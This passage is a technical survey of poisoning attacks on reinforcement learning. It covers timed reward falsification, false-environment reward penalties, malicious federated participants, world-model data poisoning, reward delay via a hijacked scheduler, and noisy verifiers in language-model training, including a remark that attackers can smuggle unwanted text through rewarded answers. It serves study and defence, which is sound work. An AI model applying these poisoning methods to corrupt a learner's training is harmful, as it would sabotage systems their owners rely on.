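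The attacker is limited in how many updates it may poison and how much it may alter each one. For rewards, the size of the alteration is the root-mean-square change. With a limit of 1, the attacker could change every reward in a batch of 100 by 1, or a single reward by 10. An attack that poisons few updates can therefore still change many rewards.

### The stability radius

Altering the data changes the policy much more at some updates than at others. Sun and colleagues measure this with the stability radius, the smallest alteration that changes the resulting policy by more than a chosen amount δ. Let π′ be the policy the agent would learn from the honest batch, and π″ the one it would learn from the altered batch. Then

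stability radius = the smallest ε such that some alteration of size at most ε gives maxₛ d(π′(s), π″(s)) > δ

Here d measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in state s, and the maximum is the value of d in the state where they differ most.

A small example shows what the radius depends on. An agent chooses between actions A and B, and its policy has one parameter, θ. It picks A with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). After choosing A, it adds 0.5 × reward × (1 − P) to θ, and after choosing B, it subtracts 0.5 × reward × P from θ. Suppose the honest reward is 0, so the honest update leaves θ unchanged, and let δ be one percentage point. The table gives the size of the false reward needed to shift P by δ in a single update.

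| Probability of A before the update | Action the agent just took | Stability radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | A or B | 0.16 |
| 99% | A | 141 |
| 99% | B | 1.4 |

False rewards easily influence an agent that has no strong preference between actions. Once the agent strongly prefers action A, a false reward for A has almost no effect, but a false reward for a single exploratory try of action B is about a hundred times as effective. An attacker with few opportunities should therefore use them on batches in which the agent has tried something unusual.

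Sun and colleagues also prove that an alteration smaller than the stability radius can lower the return only by a limited amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, their bound is about 0.24M if δ is 0.001, where M is the largest advantage, meaning the most that choosing one action can change the expected return. If δ is 0.1, the bound is over 400M, which is too loose to be useful. The bound also covers only one update, and many small shifts in the same direction can add up.

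### When to strike, and how

The attacker has a fixed number of strikes and doesn't know how vulnerable later updates will be. At each update, the attack, called VA2C-P, goes through these steps:

1. Find the most harmful alteration of the current batch within the size limit.
2. Simulate the agent's update twice, with the honest batch and with the altered one.
3. Measure how far the two resulting policies differ, averaged over the states in the batch.
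4. Send the altered batch only if this difference ranks high enough among those measured so far.

How high the difference must rank depends on how many updates remain and how many of them the attacker may still poison. Suppose training has 1,000 updates and the attacker may poison 300. If it has poisoned 100 of the first 400, it can poison 200 of the remaining 600, so it now poisons an update when the difference is in the top third of those so far.

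This rule picks the updates at which the policy would change most, and a large change need not be a harmful one. The harm has to come from the first step, in which the attacker looks for the alteration that gives the next policy the lowest return. It can't observe that return, because the agent hasn't used the next policy yet, so it estimates the return from the honest batch:

estimate = average of [new probability of a ÷ old probability of a] × [return after a − expected return in s]

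If an action earned 5 more than expected and the new policy would choose it half as often, it contributes 2.5 to the average instead of 5. The attacker wants this average as low as possible. It trains its own value network on the honest rewards to estimate the return expected in each state, because the agent's value network learns from the false rewards and would give poor estimates.

The search considers only the next policy, so the attacker can still mistakenly push the agent towards something better. The search is also slow. For a complicated learner such as PPO, the attacker changes one reward slightly, simulates the whole update to see the effect, and repeats this for every reward in the batch, so one round of the search on 1,000 rewards needs 1,000 simulated updates.

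### Careful timing against random timing

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four policy gradient algorithms: the basic version, PPO, A2C and ACKTR. The tasks were CartPole, a simulated moon landing (LunarLander), and the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah. They averaged the results over ten random seeds and compared the full attack with two weaker ones. Both weaker attacks picked at random which updates to alter. One calculated the alterations in the same way as the full attack, while the other changed the rewards in an arbitrary direction.

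Calculated alterations lowered the agents' rewards much more than arbitrary ones of the same size. Choosing which updates to attack by their vulnerability increased the damage further in almost all cases. An attacker who could switch between altering states, actions and rewards did better than one who could alter only one of them. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker couldn't read the agent's network and had to train an imitation of it on the same data. This attacker still had to know which learning algorithm the agent used.

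Arbitrary changes often did little harm, and sometimes the agent earned more with them than with no attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to the uncertainty of the environment, since pushing the agent away from one action may lead it somewhere better. Random noise is a poor test of whether a learner would survive an attack, as random label flips are for support vector machines.

They also tried a version of Behzadan and Munir's attack on DQNs, which alters each observation to make the network prefer an action the attacker has chosen. It mostly failed against policy gradient learners, even with much larger alterations. A DQN takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny shift can change its choice. A policy gradient agent samples actions according to their probabilities, so if the attacker raises the probability of the chosen action to 51%, the agent still does something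 else 49% of the time.

The abstract describes the attack as preventing agents from learning a good policy. The experiments measured the rewards agents collected during runs of fixed length (80,000 steps for A2C and ACKTR), so they show serious damage within those runs but can't show whether the agents would have learned a good policy with more training or had stopped improving.

### A false environment that is mostly honest

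In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh count time steps instead of updates. Their attacker doesn't know the agent's learning algorithm or how the environment works, and has too little computing power to find out during training. It chooses a fixed rule for falsifying rewards before training starts, so the agent in effect trains in a different environment.

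The attack exploits the fact that capable learners soon spend most of their time on whatever actions seem best. The attacker therefore designs a false environment whose best policy does badly under the true rewards, and leaves the rewards for following that policy unchanged. Once the agent has learned the policy, the attacker only has to falsify a reward when the agent explores something else. If the agent departs from the policy in 2% of its steps, and there is a 1% chance that it never learns the policy, the attacker should have to falsify at most about 3% of the rewards.

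Xu and colleagues build such environments from an arbitrary policy, which can be as simple as a neural network with random weights. In an action evasion attack, the attacker deducts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent does what the arbitrary policy would do. In a maze, this discourages the agent from going in one random direction at every location. At some junction that direction is probably the only way to the exit, so the agent never gets out. In a space without walls, the agent could take another route. An action inducing attack works better there. The attacker penalises every action except the one the arbitrary policy would choose, and an agent that moves at random is unlikely to reach the exit.

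Rewarding the agent for matching the arbitrary policy can fail completely, even where penalising it for every other action works. Suppose a good CartPole policy earns the full reward of 500, one per step, and agrees with the arbitrary policy on half of the steps, while the arbitrary policy drops the pole after 20 steps. With a bonus of 5 for each agreement, the good policy scores 500 + 250 × 5 = 1,750 and the arbitrary one scores 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. With a penalty of 5 for each disagreement, the good policy scores 500 − 250 × 5 = −750 and the arbitrary one scores 20. The first version of the paper, from May 2022, reports that bonuses of any size left CartPole agents unharmed while penalties ruined their policies.

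### What 2% of the steps can do

The tests used eight control tasks and six algorithms, including Q-learning variants and PPO. The table shows results on Hopper for soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3), which both learn from a replay memory. Each score is the average over ten runs.

| Share of steps the attacker could falsify | SAC, action evasion | SAC, action inducing | TD3, action evasion | TD3, action inducing |
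|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,496 | 3,496 | 3,502 | 3,502 |
| 0.1% | 3,463 | 3,397 | 3,443 | 3,452 |
| 0.5% | 3,335 | 3,489 | 2,845 | 3,072 |
| 1% | 2,220 | 2,224 | 159 | 963 |
| 2% | 55 | 2,901 | 23 | 1,501 |

An attacker who picked 2% of the steps at random left SAC at 3,492 and TD3 at 3,021.

These scores are unusually strong evidence because Xu and colleagues tested the policy under the true rewards after every block of training and recorded the best result of the run. A best score of 55 means that no policy they tested could hop properly, so the agent hadn't learned to hop and then lost the skill. It most likely converged to a bad policy. When they counted the falsified steps in another task, MountainCar, the agents rarely took a penalised action after the first few blocks of training, as one would expect if they had converged.

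The results are less regular than they look from the 2% figures for action evasion. Action inducing did less damage at 2% than at 1% with both algorithms, and some averages cover runs with very different results. At 1%, SAC's average of about 2,220 may well combine runs that failed with runs in which the attacker used up its budget and the agent recovered. Neither attack was consistently better across the eight tasks, and a few combinations failed, such as those against one of the Q-learning variants on LunarLander.

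Knowing the task helps the attacker a great deal. In the May 2022 version, the attacker first trained a good policy and then penalised the victim for acting like it. Two Q-learning variants ended with the lowest possible scores when the attacker falsified 4% of steps in MountainCar and 2% in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm. Such an attacker needs its own access to the environment before the victim starts, and about as much training as the victim.

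The attack also shows why flipping the signs of only a few rewards has little effect. If an attacker flips every reward, the best policy in the false environment is the worst one in reality, but the attacker can never stop, because the agent would receive a false reward at every step even after settling on that policy. When limited to 1% of steps on Hopper, sign flipping left TD3 with a score of 3,157 and SAC with 3,521, slightly above SAC's score without an attack.

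Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with VA2C-P on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot trained with PPO. They used the limits and code of Sun and colleagues and measured the average reward over the whole of training. Without an attack, the agent averaged 30.1. VA2C-P without access to the agent's network reduced this to 25.5, and action evasion reduced it to 14.8 with an arbitrary policy and to −2.2 with an expert policy to penalise. Action evasion also took 136 seconds of computing, compared with 7,050 for VA2C-P. The settings apparently allowed both attackers to alter all of the training data, so the comparison doesn't test VA2C-P's main strength, its choice of when to attack. It shows that a simple rule followed throughout training can do more damage, with less computing, than a search for the worst next step.

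### Few steps, large penalties

These attackers falsified few rewards but changed each one a lot. On Hopper, a good policy earns up to about 4 per step, and the attacker deducted 25. In MountainCar, every unaltered reward is −1, and the attacker deducted 2.5. It could deduct up to 200 over an episode, twice the 100-point difference between the best and worst policies.

The attack looks larger when measured by the total reward deducted than by the share of steps altered. Training on Hopper lasted 600,000 steps, so a 2% budget allowed 12,000 false rewards and a total deduction of up to 300,000. A competent agent earning 3.5 per step would collect 2.1 million in that time, so the attacker could remove up to about 14% of that reward.

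A defender who knows the normal range of rewards could reject a sudden −21 on Hopper. This would make the attack harder but not impossible, because the attacker can use smaller penalties on more steps and also raise the rewards of the actions it wants the agent to take. Xu and colleagues suggest changing how the agent explores. If the agent treated its estimates as less certain because some rewards might be false, it would keep returning to promising actions that had received a few bad rewards, and the attacker would have to falsify another reward each time. They didn't test this on deep learners, and the extra exploration would slow training when nobody is attacking.

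### One bad machine among several

In federated reinforcement learning, several machines train one policy without sharing their raw data. A central server sends the current policy to every machine. Each machine improves the policy using its own experience and sends back the result. The server then averages the results and starts the next round. Organisations use this arrangement to protect private data or reduce communication, but it means the server can't check the experience behind an update.

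*Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies an attacker who falsifies only the rewards of the machines they control. Someone could do this by buying a device that takes part in the training and feeding its sensors false signals. The device then runs the normal training program on false rewards and sends the server a harmful policy.

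To choose the false rewards r̂, the attacker calculates how the agent's training objective J depends on the rewards r, and moves them in the direction that lowers it fastest:

r̂ = r − ε × ∇J / ‖∇J‖

The objective often depends on a value network, called the critic, which the machine also shares with the server. The attacker therefore keeps two critics. It trains a private one on the true rewards to plan the attack, and a public one on the false rewards to send to the server. This worked better than using a single critic for both.

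With ε = 1, one malicious machine lowered the shared policy's performance in systems of three or four machines. The damage to systems using basic policy gradients was obvious in CartPole but slight in Inverted Pendulum, another balancing task. Systems using PPO were damaged more, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the more precise attack that the two critics allow. Subtracting random amounts from the rewards had very little effect on the PPO systems because the honest machines outweighed the attacker.

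The limit ε applies to a whole sequence of rewards. If the attacker spreads a limit of 1 evenly over 300 steps, each reward changes by less than 0.06. With ε = 100, a single machine could poison a system of 100 machines, but each reward could then change by almost 6. For comparison, the reward in CartPole is 1 per step.

This trade-off arises because each of the n machines has a weight of 1/n in the average, so a lone attacker needs a larger deviation as the system grows. An attacker who controls a constant share of the machines doesn't have this problem. In CartPole, Ma and colleagues found that the same proportion of malicious machines was enough at every size from 4 to 100. That proportion was presumably about a quarter, since one machine in four was enough in the smallest system. Adding honest participants therefore protects against a fixed number of attackers, but offers little protection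 if anyone can register many devices.

They also tried a defence in which the server tests each policy for ten episodes and weights it by its average reward. If three honest policies score 200 each and a malicious one scores 50, the malicious policy's weight falls from 25% to 50/650, or about 8%. In tests with two machines, the defence often improved the result but didn't restore normal performance, and the more complex HalfCheetah task remained vulnerable.

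The weighting formula also fails when rewards are negative, as they often are early in training on some tasks. If an honest policy scores −200 and a malicious one −600, dividing each score by the total of −800 gives the malicious policy a weight of 75%. Ranking the policies or shifting the scores first would avoid this problem.

### Robust averaging

A malicious machine can send the server any numbers without training at all. With ordinary averaging, one such machine can ruin the result. Suppose four honest machines send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a network weight, and a fifth sends −100. The average is about −19. The median is 1.0, and so is the trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Engineers call methods like these Byzantine-robust, after a classic problem about reaching agreement when some participants lie.

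*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) shows that robust averaging is not enough. A policy has many weights, and an attacker can send values that look normal one by one but together point in a harmful direction. Earlier attackers tried to move the average update as far as possible from its honest value, but a large move does not always harm the policy. If the honest update is (1, 0), changing it to (3, 0) moves it by 2 units, but the policy still changes in the right direction, only faster. Changing it to (0.8, −0.6) moves it by only 0.63 units but rotates it by 37 degrees.

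Their attack maximises this rotation. It first searches for the most harmful direction for the malicious updates, then for the length that makes them most effective under the server's averaging rule. A small rotation repeated every round makes the policy drift towards a poor solution.

Fang and colleagues tested six averaging methods on CartPole, LunarLander and Inverted Pendulum, and the rotation attack did serious damage even to the robust ones. The hardest method to beat was FedPG-BR, designed specifically for reinforcement learning, which withstood the earlier attacks but not the rotation attack. Its server accepts only updates that roughly match the median update in direction and length, and combines them with an update computed from experience it has collected itself.

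Their own defence limits how far one machine's influence can spread. The server divides the machines into separate groups, and each group trains its own policy. After training, the policies vote on each action. If the actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, the system instead takes the geometric median of the policies' choices, a central point that a few extreme values can't move far.

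Each malicious machine belongs to one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote. Suppose ten groups vote 8 to 2 for moving left. Two malicious machines in different groups can at most change the result to 6 to 4, so the system still moves left. Three could force a tie. In the experiments, this voting system performed about as well under attack as ordinary averaging did with no attack.

The guarantee means that an attack won't change the system's action in a given state, but that action may be a bad one even without an attack. Each policy also learns from only a fraction of the machines, which could matter more on tasks harder than these three. The guarantee holds only up to a certain number of malicious machines, so it doesn't protect against someone who can register more than that.

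Researchers disagree about which federated attack is more realistic. Fang and colleagues leave out attacks on rewards and environments because they consider them often impractical, while Ma and colleagues consider them easy to carry out. Which attack is easier probably depends on the device. Its owner may find it easier to mislead a sensor than to replace the training software, especially if the manufacturer has locked it. An intruder who controls the computer can send any updates they want. A defence has to cover both kinds of attack, and decentralised training of language models raises the same problem. Work on robust Q-learning also continues, for example in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026).

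### Poisoning a learned model of the world

Some agents plan using a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will respond to their actions. Before acting, the agent uses it to simulate many sequences of actions and picks the one with the highest predicted return. If prediction errors make a bad sequence score highest, the agent will choose it even though its planning works correctly and its rewards have not been tampered with.

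In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked a world model while its owner was adapting it to new data. The model had been trained on a million clean records, and the owner then trained it on 5,000 new ones. The attacker could change the recorded next state in 10% of the new records, and so altered 500, about 0.05% of all the data the model learned from.

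The attacker first searches for a harmful world model whose predictions stay close to reality, then alters the 500 records so that ordinary training on the new data moves the victim's model towards the harmful one. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the victim's network and its weights.

Performance fell in all twelve simulated tasks, by between 4% (a running cheetah, from 838 to 806) and 25% (a running dog, from 637 to 478). Randomly chosen alterations did slightly more damage than the planned ones in a block-stacking task and considerably more in a pushing task. Hu and colleagues had chosen settings that made the attack harder to detect, and it did more harm when they relaxed those settings.

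A loss of this size makes the agent worse but leaves it usable. The attack also started from a model that already worked, so the experiments don't show whether similar poisoning could stop an untrained agent from learning. When the researchers replaced the victim's model with the harmful one, a walking humanoid's score fell from 868 to 307. Poisoned data lowered it only to 775, so the poisoning failed to cause most of the harm the attacker had planned.

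But the poisoned records were hard to find. Hu and colleagues tested a detector that flags an accumulation of unusually large prediction errors, and it did barely better than guessing on the pushing and walking tasks. Discarding the records with the largest errors during training made the humanoid's performance worse, possibly because the filter removed clean records and kept the poisoned ones.

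## Rewards that arrive late

An attacker can ruin a Q-learning agent by delivering its genuine rewards at the wrong time. In *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Sarkar, Feng and colleagues trained agents on Pong and Breakout while an attacker delayed rewards by at most eight steps. The Pong agents lost almost every point, and the Breakout agents scored almost nothing. Of all attacks on training, this one most resembles network denial of service, because it interferes only with delivery. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Sarkar and colleagues with first identifying the weakness.

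### Why each reward needs its own action

Nothing in the Q-learning update checks that a reward came from the action recorded with it. Suppose a car learns to stay in its lane, and every reward arrives one step late:

| Step | Action | True reward | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive straight | 0 | 0 (nothing has arrived yet) |
| 2 | Steer into the lane | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Steer out of the lane | −1 | 1 |
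| 4 | Drive straight | 0 | −1 |

If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, each action's estimate becomes its recorded reward. The estimate is now 1 for steering out of the lane and −1 for driving straight afterwards. The recorded rewards still add up to 0, as the true ones do, so someone who checked only the total would not notice a difference.

More training can correct this error if the delay is constant and the next state shows what the agent did. Whenever the car is outside the lane at step 4, the agent records −1. With γ = 0.9, the target for steering out at step 3 becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. If the car stays in the lane, the true reward is 0 and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so the agent learns to stay. But if something puts the car back in its lane before step 4, the state looks the same after either action, so both actions get the same target on average and the agent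 can't learn which one was right.

Q-learning copes with games like chess, where the only reward comes at the end. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes such sparse rewards from rewards that exist at every step but reach the agent late. A sparse reward arrives with the move that ended the game, so the updates can pass it back from there, one move at a time. *RUDDER* (2018) proves that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps between an action and its reward. If an attacker holds back a reward, it arrives at a later step than the one that earned it, so the updates start passing it back from the wrong step.

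### The attacker's store of rewards

Sarkar and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over the scheduler, the part of a robot's software that decides which task runs next. Their example is ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, which lets users replace the scheduler and makes few security checks. A robot often computes its rewards from camera images or position readings, so the attacker can delay a reward by postponing the task that computes it. The attacker can also read the learner's memory, for instance by observing how programs use the processor's cache, but can't write to it. Write access is much harder to get because operating systems keep programs apart.

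At each step, the attacker adds the newest reward to a store and picks one stored reward to release. The agent pairs that reward with its current state and action. The attacker must discard any reward older than the age limit, so the attack erases some rewards as well as delaying others.

Choosing which reward to release is itself a reinforcement learning problem, and the attacker trains a second DQN to solve it while the victim is learning. Ideally, this network's reward would be the victim's failure at the end of training, but such a distant reward would be too hard to learn from. Sarkar and colleagues replaced it with one that the attacker can compute at every step:

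attacker's reward = −Σₐ π′(a) Q(s, a)

Here Q holds the victim's estimates before the update, and π′(a) is the probability of action a under its estimates after learning from the released reward. Suppose the victim rates moving up at 1 and moving down at 0. The attacker gets −0.7 if the update would leave a 70% preference for up, and a better reward of −0.3 if it would leave a 70% preference for down. The attacker therefore tries to push the victim towards actions with low Q values.

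This measure relies on the victim's own estimates, which carry little information early in training. If the attack works, they may never become informative.

### What a delay of eight steps did

Sarkar and colleagues attacked double DQNs and tested them on separate games after each training episode, so the scores reflect the policies themselves. Under the optimised attack, scores stayed near −21 in Pong and near zero in Breakout. Releasing stored rewards at random or delaying every reward by eight steps did about as much damage.

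A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, so the lowest possible score is −21. An untrained agent already scores close to that, so the attacker only has to keep it from improving. Because the scores under every attack are at the bottom of the scale, the experiment can't show whether the optimised version is stronger than random shuffling. For the same reason, raising the limit from 8 to 16 steps unsurprisingly added very little. A limit of one or two steps would have been more informative, but Sarkar and colleagues did not try one.

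They also attacked networks that had already learned to play. Scores fell roughly exponentially as training continued, again even when the attacker shuffled rewards at random. Late rewards can therefore prevent an agent from learning a skill and make it lose one it already has. In the runs from scratch, the low scores could reflect either a plateau or convergence to a bad policy, and the two could be distinguished only by examining the agents' estimates.

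Optimisation helped much more when the attacker wanted a particular behaviour. In these tests, the attacker tried to make the agent keep still in situations where a well-trained agent would move. Optimised timing achieved this far more often than random timing. A simple rule also worked well. In those situations, the attacker released the highest stored reward if the agent preferred to keep still, and the lowest if it didn't.

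Sun and colleagues had argued the opposite for policy gradient learners, that lowering the return is usually harder than teaching the learner a policy the attacker has chosen. The difference probably comes from the task, since almost any policy loses in Pong and the attacker doesn't need to find a bad one.

Because random shuffling works, the attack is also more realistic than the threat model suggests. An attacker who only wants to make the agent useless needs to control the scheduler but not to read the learner's memory. A badly configured scheduler could do similar damage by accident.

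### Why so short a delay does so much harm

An eight-step delay is short in Pong, where the decisive move often comes well before the point, but the car example suggests why it still matters. Eight steps after a point, the ball has left the screen, and apart from the scoreboard the picture looks much the same whoever won. The agent therefore has almost nothing to connect the reward with the play that earned it.

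Breakout is harder to explain by wrong credit, because a broken brick stays missing and the agent could in principle learn from that. Discarded rewards could also contribute, and Sarkar and colleagues ran no experiment to separate the two effects.

Their evidence covers two games and one family of algorithms. A policy gradient method that reinforces each action according to the full return that follows it should tolerate short delays better. A reward that arrives eight steps late still counts towards the action that earned it, and with γ = 0.99 that action loses only about 8% of its credit. The actions in between get credit they don't deserve, but much of this should average out over many episodes. This argument alone doesn't show that PPO is safe, because PPO usually relies partly on learned value estimates, and no method can learn from a reward that never arrives.

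### Time stamps that keep rewards in order

A simple defence is to put a secure time stamp on incoming data and reject any reward that arrives out of order. The attacker can no longer shuffle rewards but can still discard some and shift the rest. In the version Sarkar and colleagues tested, the attacker waited until the store held eight rewards, discarded up to about half of them, oldest first, and released the others in their original order.

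The Pong agents still scored about −20, and the Breakout agents stayed far below normal. The optimised attack now did clearly more damage than random shifting, and the gap widened as training went on. Random shifting still ruined a network that had already learned to play.

The defence fails because rewards can arrive in order and still be matched to the wrong actions, as almost all of them are in the car example. A stricter learner could use each reward's time stamp to find the state and action from that moment and attach the reward to them. Delays would then only postpone learning, though discarded rewards would still be missing. Sarkar and colleagues expect that guaranteeing this synchrony will often require hardware support.

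### Learners that keep the label

Research on delayed feedback without an attacker gives good reason to expect that labels would help. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that late rewards mainly slow learning and hardly affect an agent's final performance, as long as the agent knows which action each reward belongs to.

*Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) studies how delayed feedback affects regret, the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. It analyzes algorithms that explore by using optimistic value estimates for whatever they haven't tried enough. Random delays add a term to the regret bound that is proportional to the average delay and hardly grows with the length of training. If feedback takes 50 episodes on average, about 50 episodes' worth is outstanding at any time, however long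 training lasts. The guarantees are similar whether the agent updates as soon as feedback arrives or waits until it has collected more.

Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, prove that regret can grow as slowly as √(K + D) even when an adversary chooses the delays, where K is the number of episodes and D is the sum of all the delays. With 10,000 episodes and feedback from each delayed by eight episodes, this square root is 300 instead of 100. The agent's total regret is about three times as large, but its average regret per episode still shrinks towards zero. Their bound was weaker for the hardest case, in which costs change adversarially and the agent sees only the costs along its own path. *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) closed most of that gap.

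These guarantees require the learner to know which episode each piece of feedback came from. Lancewicki and colleagues also assume that the adversary fixes the delays in advance, whereas Sarkar and colleagues' attacker watches the learner and reacts.

Discarded feedback does more harm than delayed feedback because the agent never receives it. Still, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) finds that missing states and rewards only multiply the regret by a factor, so the agent still learns. An attacker who always discards the same informative rewards would be harder to handle. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies agents that can never see some of their rewards, so it defines their best policy by a worst-case standard.

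### Learning without labels

If rewards arrive without labels, an agent can still work out which actions earned them by changing its behaviour less often. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) consider an agent that repeatedly chooses among a few actions, with no states, and sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive at each step. Their algorithm repeats one action for a long stretch. If delays never exceed eight steps and the agent repeats an action 1,000 times, at most eight rewards from earlier actions can be included in the total. With a known bound on the average delay, the agent loses only slightly more reward than it would if rewards were labelled.

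An agent in a game can't use this method directly, because its state keeps changing. Mondal and Aggarwal (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward*, instead fix one action for each state over a long period. Their agent receives a separate reward total for each state, which identifies the state a reward came from but not the action that earned it. The extra regret grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, which makes the guarantee useless for a game with as many screens as Pong. They call the case where rewards carry no labels identifying their source "notoriously difficult to analyze". Sarkar and colleagues' victims face that case, and they also aren't told that their rewards are late.

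Another approach is to estimate the delay. Campbell's *Multiple Model Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Poissonian Time Delays* extends Q-learning to rewards that may arrive out of order or overlap. The agent keeps separate estimates for different possible average delays and tests which one fits. The method provably converges, and it outperformed ordinary Q-learning in simulations and on a small mobile robot.

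A related fix works for deep networks when the delay is known. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) studies actions that take effect late. Its agent shifts the entries in its replay memory to pair each action with the state in which it was carried out. This agent did best in 39 of 42 experiments, and on Atari games the agent that ignored the delay did worst.

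In *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*, Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) studied unknown delays in mobile networks, where the effect of giving a user more bandwidth takes time to appear in the measurements. They trained DQN, DDPG and SAC agents with delays modelled on a test network. The ordinary versions learned slowly or erratically. Versions with a second neural network, which predicted each delay and credited the reward to the right action, improved smoothly and reduced breaches of the latency limits by up to 25%.

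The ordinary agents failed less completely than those on Pong. A network's average latency probably changes gradually, so a slightly late reward is often close to the correct one. The repair also requires a record of the true past delays to train the predictor, and those delays must follow some pattern. An attacker could hide the true delays and choose new ones at random.

### Late results in language-model systems

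Attacks on timing have since reached language models, but the clearest example targets agents already in use and doesn't affect their training. *ChronosAttack* (2026) describes an attacker who delays the results of an agent's tools, without altering them, to steer the agent towards a chosen decision.

In training, delays usually come from how the system is built. To save time, many systems generate answers on one group of machines while another group updates the model, so an answer may come from a version several updates old. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO, a policy gradient method common in language-model training, performed worse as this lag grew and collapsed at a lag of 32 updates. A corrected method stayed stable. Each reward is still credited to the right answer, so the problem is outdated data.

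Short lags seem much less harmful. With the lag limited to three updates, *DORA* (2026) found that 55.6% of answers one update old were correct, compared with 58.9% of fresh ones. The gap vanished among questions of equal difficulty. It had appeared because harder questions need longer answers, which take longer to finish, so more of the older answers were to hard questions. The older answers were therefore as good as the fresh ones, but learning from them could still be harmful.

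A delay can also make a reward wrong. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives an automatic checker 30 or 90 seconds, depending on the programming language, and reports a timeout to the agent as a failed proof. Anyone who could slow the checker down could therefore make correct programs count as failures.

*Code-A1* (2026) handles unresponsive checks more cautiously. The system tries each check up to five times, waiting a minute between attempts, and assigns a reward of zero if they all fail. The learner compares answers only within a group, so if the whole group gets zero, the model doesn't change. The safeguard would fail if only some answers in a group timed out, because those would look worse than the rest.

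An accidental loss of synchronization can be as damaging as a deliberate one. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a single misplaced boundary in the environment where the model ran its code could leave about 40 subsequent steps without feedback and corrupt the reward for the whole attempt.

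## Wrong rewards in the training of language models

A program that checks a language model's answers may reject "0.5" because its reference answer is "1/2", or pass faulty code because its tests miss the fault. Almost all research on wrong rewards in this kind of training concerns accidental errors like these, or errors that researchers added to imitate them, rather than deliberate attacks. The research therefore mainly shows what errors an attacker would have to cause.

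### Comparing answers within a group

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. A verifier compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the code against tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 or 0. Sometimes the verifier is another language model, called a judge.

Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, but GRPO compares several answers to the same question:

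1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. It changes the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers and one is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If the verifier rejects the right answer, all four rewards are 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. If the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts one wrong answer, the wrong answer gets the advantage of 1.73.

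The advantage applies to every word of an answer, including words that did not help make it correct. An attacker can use this to spread unwanted text along with correct answers.

### The point where learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how many random errors GRPO can tolerate. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their threshold depends on the difference:

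J = TPR − FPR

Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly. Right answers receive an average reward of TPR and wrong answers receive FPR, so the gap between them is J = TPR − FPR. Subtracting the group mean leaves this gap unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ makes it J/σ.

The algorithm doesn't change p directly. It changes a score z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). On average, an update moves z by −η p(1 − p) J/σ, where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) appears because the model needs both right and wrong answers to compare. A small change in z then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

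change in p per update = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor after the minus sign except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves or gets worse. If J is above zero, the model makes steadily fewer mistakes. If J is zero, it only drifts at random, and if J is below zero, it gets steadily worse. A model that never answers a question correctly (p = 1) can't improve on that question at any value of J.

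If random errors flip a share f of the rewards, TPR is 1 − f and FPR is f, so J = 1 − 2f. The model still learns with 40% of the rewards flipped, when J is 0.2, but not with 50% flipped, when J is 0. In Q-learning, random sign flips also multiply the average reward by 1 − 2f.

The model learns more slowly at 40%, though. When it gets half its answers wrong, σ is 0.5 with or without the flips, so it learns at a fifth of the normal speed. When it gets only a tenth wrong, the flips also raise σ from 0.30 to 0.49, and it learns at about an eighth of the normal speed. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive.

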